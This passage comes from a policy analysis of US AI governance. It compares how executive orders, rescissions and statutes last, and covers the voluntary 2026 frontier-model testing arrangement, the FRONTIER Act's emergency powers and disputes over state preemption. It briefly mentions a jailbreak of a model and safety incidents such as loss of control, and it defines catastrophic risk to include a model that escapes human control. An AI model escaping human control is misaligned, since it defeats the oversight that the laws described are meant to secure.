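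The developer's legal position depends mainly on what its employees knew. If an employee had seen the user describe an attack and let the conversation continue, the company would face a serious risk of liability under section 842(p). If the company discovers the conversation only afterward, none of the weapons laws in the table clearly requires it to tell the government, though it would have strong reason to call the FBI.

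The release is the hardest part of this case for these laws to reach. The developer released the model months before this user asked it anything, and no law in the table required the developer to fix the filter first. The model would stay on sale even if the user were successfully prosecuted.

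## How long executive rules last compared with statutes

The criminal laws on weapons will still apply after the next presidential election unless Congress repeals them. Most of the duties the government has placed on AI developers so far are much easier to end, because the executive branch created them and can usually withdraw them without Congress.

### Six ways an executive measure can end

| How it ends | What it takes | Typical speed |
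|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The President signs a new order | One day |
| Rescission | The agency makes a new rule and explains why | Months to years |
| Congressional disapproval | Majorities in both houses and the President's signature | A few months |
| Court ruling | Someone with standing to sue proves a legal flaw | Weeks for a temporary block, often a year or more for a final decision |
| Expiry of the statute | Congress fails to renew it | A date fixed in advance |
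| Non-enforcement | Officials stop applying the measure | One day |

A President can revoke a predecessor's executive order without giving reasons or inviting comments, because the Administrative Procedure Act governs agencies and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the Act. Revoking an order doesn't repeal the rules that agencies have already finished under it, but President Biden's AI order was especially easy to undo because the Commerce Department had only proposed its permanent reporting rule.

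An agency that rescinds a finished rule normally has to go through notice and comment again and justify the change. The main precedent is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. It rescinded the requirement in 1981, after President Reagan took office, because carmakers were planning to install automatic belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the department because it hadn't explained why it didn't require airbags instead. Four justices added that a change of administration is a reasonable basis for reconsidering a rule, as long as the agency stays within the law.

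Even a program that began with a memo can be hard to end. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security began protecting from deportation some immigrants who had come to the United States as children, and in 2017 it tried to stop. In *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court agreed that the department could end the program, but voted five to four to set aside this attempt because the department hadn't considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending benefits such as work permits, or how much about 700,000 people relied on the program. The Court also refused to consider new reasons that the department gave nine months after its decision.

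An agency that wanted to drop an AI testing rule would therefore have to consider keeping part of it. That takes time, but a determined agency can usually do it. Courts would enforce this requirement only if someone sued, and developers would mostly welcome the repeal. In *State Farm*, the challengers included car insurers, who expected to pay for more injuries without the rule. Insurers that cover businesses against cyberattacks might be able to bring a similar case.

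These precedents give export rules little protection. Congress exempted Commerce's export control work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so the department can drop an export rule as quickly as it can impose one.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a recent rule by passing a resolution with simple majorities, and senators can't filibuster it. The President can veto the resolution, so the Act is mainly a risk to rules from the last months of an outgoing administration. In November 2000, the workplace safety agency OSHA finished a rule on injuries from repetitive movement after about ten years of work. Congress and the new President, George W. Bush, canceled it in March 2001. An agency can't reissue a canceled rule in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a law that allows it, so an AI rule canceled this way might never return. The Act doesn't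 cover an order to a single company.

Courts vary a lot in how quickly they rule against executive actions. Judge Lin suspended most of the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, while the emergency tariffs lasted about a year before the Supreme Court ruled against them.

Measures can also end because the statute behind them expires. When most of the Defense Production Act lapsed in late 2025, developers could have argued that they did not have to file reports under any AI rule based on it.

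Non-enforcement is the hardest of the six to challenge. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. Statutes can also go unenforced. After the 2024 TikTok law took effect, President Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it while he arranged a sale of the app.

### Measured lifetimes

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which included the reporting duty for large models, on October 30, 2023. Trump revoked it on the day he took office. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export rule, restricted the sale of advanced chips to most countries and the transfer of some model weights. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

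| Measure | Began | Ended | Lifetime | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 30, 2023 | January 20, 2025 | 448 days | Revocation by a new President |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 13, 2025 | May 13, 2025 | 120 days | Announced rescission and non-enforcement |
| June letter to Anthropic | June 12, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | 18 days | Withdrawal after a deal |
| Chemical plant security program | October 2006 | July 2023 | Almost 17 years | Congress let the statute expire |
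| Safety review of new drugs before sale | June 1938 | Still in force | 88 years | Not applicable |

The difference is large, but the table exaggerates it. The first two measures ended because of the same election, and Commerce may have meant the letter to be short-lived. Some executive orders last for decades. President Johnson's 1965 order against job discrimination by federal contractors lasted more than 59 years, until January 2025, because no President before Trump chose to revoke it.

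An executive measure can therefore last if every later President is willing to keep it. That is unlikely for AI, since the two most recent Presidents have disagreed about AI policy. The White House fact sheet for the June 2026 order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still lists eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" as an achievement.

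Statutes can also lapse if Congress does not renew them. The House voted 409–1 in 2023 to renew the chemical security program, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the program expired. The drug law's safety review has no expiry date, so its opponents would have to pass a repeal to end it. Congress has instead strengthened the law, for example in 1962 by requiring proof that new drugs work.

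### The voluntary arrangement since June 2026

The current federal arrangement for frontier models rests mostly on Trump's executive order of June 2. Fortune (2026) reports that he had planned to sign a version on May 21 in front of technology executives but canceled the event because he didn't like parts of the text. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the cancellation followed an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, among others. The May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, and the final order cut this to 30.

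Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. This arrangement resembles the sample testing duty, but it is voluntary and its test concerns cyberattacks, so a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking might not qualify.

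The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that joined the scheme couldn't use the order to hold officials to the 30-day limit.

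The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but didn't publish it. By then, it had influenced one release. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but limited it to a small group at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly, 12 days after the limited launch.

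On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The government can't sue a company just for breaking it. Trump signed an executive order the same day, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

### Whether this is licensing in fact

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It also argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the AI policy advocacy group ARI, likewise calls the arrangement a de facto licensing scheme.

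The administration responds that companies choose to take part. When Trump signed the June order, the White House said the order let developers "voluntarily share cutting-edge cyber models". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

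The June letter relied on export control law, so it didn't violate the order, despite the order's promise not to require licenses. That promise covers only what the order's section on frontier models authorizes, and another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Center for American Progress calls the letter a stark contradiction of the promise, and the letter did make the promise much less useful to developers.

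The events of June and July look a lot like licensing. Two weeks after the government forced a competitor to withdraw its models, OpenAI changed its launch because the government asked, and it launched broadly only after officials agreed. But these events don't show that the government punishes companies for refusing to join the framework, which was unfinished when Commerce wrote to Anthropic. The government said it was acting on a security problem in a model already on sale. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate.

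The pressure on a developer also depends on what else the government could do to it. A company with many foreign users has good reason to fear an export letter, and one with defense customers may fear a supply-chain risk designation. A developer that sells only to American businesses and has no federal contracts could refuse with much less risk. The voluntary scheme therefore has roughly the same gaps as the statutes the government could use against developers that refuse.

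Companies might also comply without being threatened. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, warned that voluntary frameworks can become standards of care once most of an industry joins. After a disaster, a court or an insurer might ask why one developer skipped a review that its competitors accepted. The firm also noted that the NSA's criteria are classified, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered.

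A developer could try to challenge the threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and mentioned possible prosecution. The state called the notices advice, but the Supreme Court treated them as informal censorship. To use this precedent, a developer would have to show that officials had threatened it and that releasing a model is protected speech, which is uncertain. A request that didn't mention penalties would be hard to challenge, even if developers remembered what had happened to Anthropic.

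### What the FRONTIER Act would authorize

The leading statutory alternative is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Rep. Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Rep. Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026), the bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on the largest companies.

The bill would require all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, including theft of model weights and loss of control of a model. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. These requirements would close much of the gap in the 2022 cyber reporting law, which covers only what happens to a company's own systems. Large developers would also have to pay for a yearly outside audit and publish a safety framework that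 covers the security of their weights. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a government-licensed assessor.

The bill's biggest addition is section 8, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that the model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers, such as a biological weapon or a model that escapes human control. No current statute so clearly gives an official this power over AI.

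| | June letter to Anthropic | Emergency order under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Exports and access by foreign persons | Development, release and internal use |
| Reasons | A general risk of diversion, without technical details | A stated basis and conditions for ending the order |
| Duration | Until further notice | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one |
| Renewal | Not needed | Only on a fresh finding |
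| Review | Very limited | A hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, then the courts |

An order under section 8 would probably survive a major questions challenge, because Congress would have expressly granted the power. Commerce would still have to prove its case, and the jailbreak in Fable probably wouldn't have met the bill's definition if it exposed only minor flaws, as Anthropic claimed.

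Section 8 would also be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit the improvised use of other statutes, but a future Secretary could still avoid Section 8 by citing a different reason, such as the risk in Lutnick's letter that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Congress could prevent this by applying the same deadlines and court review to any federal order that withdraws a model, whatever its stated reason.

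Other bills would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to oversee it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

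*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November, by at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. The new Congress starts in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must start again. Trump can veto the new Congress's bills. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even getting past a Senate filibuster would take four Republicans. A safety law before 2029 will therefore probably need Trump's consent or a lot of Republican support.

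### The dispute over state laws

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the sponsors' June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its treatment of state laws would make it do more harm than good. The narrower July bill targeted the transparency, audit and incident reporting duties in laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois, but left alone general laws, protections for minors and rules for companies that use AI.

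On November 19, Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand, an approach called floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she hasn't released the full text. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. Floor preemption might make the bill easier for Democrats to support but harder to get past Trump, whose administration wants a single national standard.

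Developers have a reasonable argument for one standard, since 50 sets of audit rules would cost more without necessarily making models safer. Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group CCIA, made a similar case at a December debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

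State laws also protect against federal neglect. If Congress overrode them and a later administration stopped enforcing the federal law, developers could end up with fewer duties in practice than before. Floor preemption would reduce this danger, as would another part of the July bill, which lets state attorneys general who opt in seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the reporting and audit duties. But they couldn't issue emergency orders, which would still depend on the Secretary of Commerce being willing to act.

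### Speed and revision against stability and review

Executive action takes effect faster than legislation. The June letter made Anthropic withdraw two models almost immediately, and Biden's order produced mandatory reports within about three months. By contrast, CISA's rule under the 2022 cyber reporting law was still not in force more than four years after Congress ordered it. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days for each of its main rules, which looks optimistic given that delay.

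Executive measures are also easier to revise as models change. The length of the government's review fell by two-thirds in the 12 days between the canceled signing and the final order. But as far as outsiders can tell, that change followed lobbying, not new evidence about how long a review should take. Notice-and-comment rulemaking would have slowed the change and required the government to explain it.

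A statute can allow some revision if Congress delegates the details. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Commerce official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks by rule. However, the official could raise the computing threshold above 10²⁶ operations but apparently couldn't lower it. If better methods let developers train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

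Stability matters most for duties that take years to produce benefits. A developer is unlikely to build expensive security for its weights to meet a standard that may disappear after an election, and outside auditors have little reason to train staff for work that the next President might abolish. The FRONTIER Act would also give developers a hearing and let them ask a court to overturn a bad order, whereas OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal when it delayed GPT-5.6. The government still needs a power it can use within hours against a sudden danger, but Congress can write that power into a statute with a deadline, as section 8 does. Executive measures alone make more sense as a stopgap while Congress negotiates, and the stopgap could last until at least 2029 if Trump vetoes the bill.
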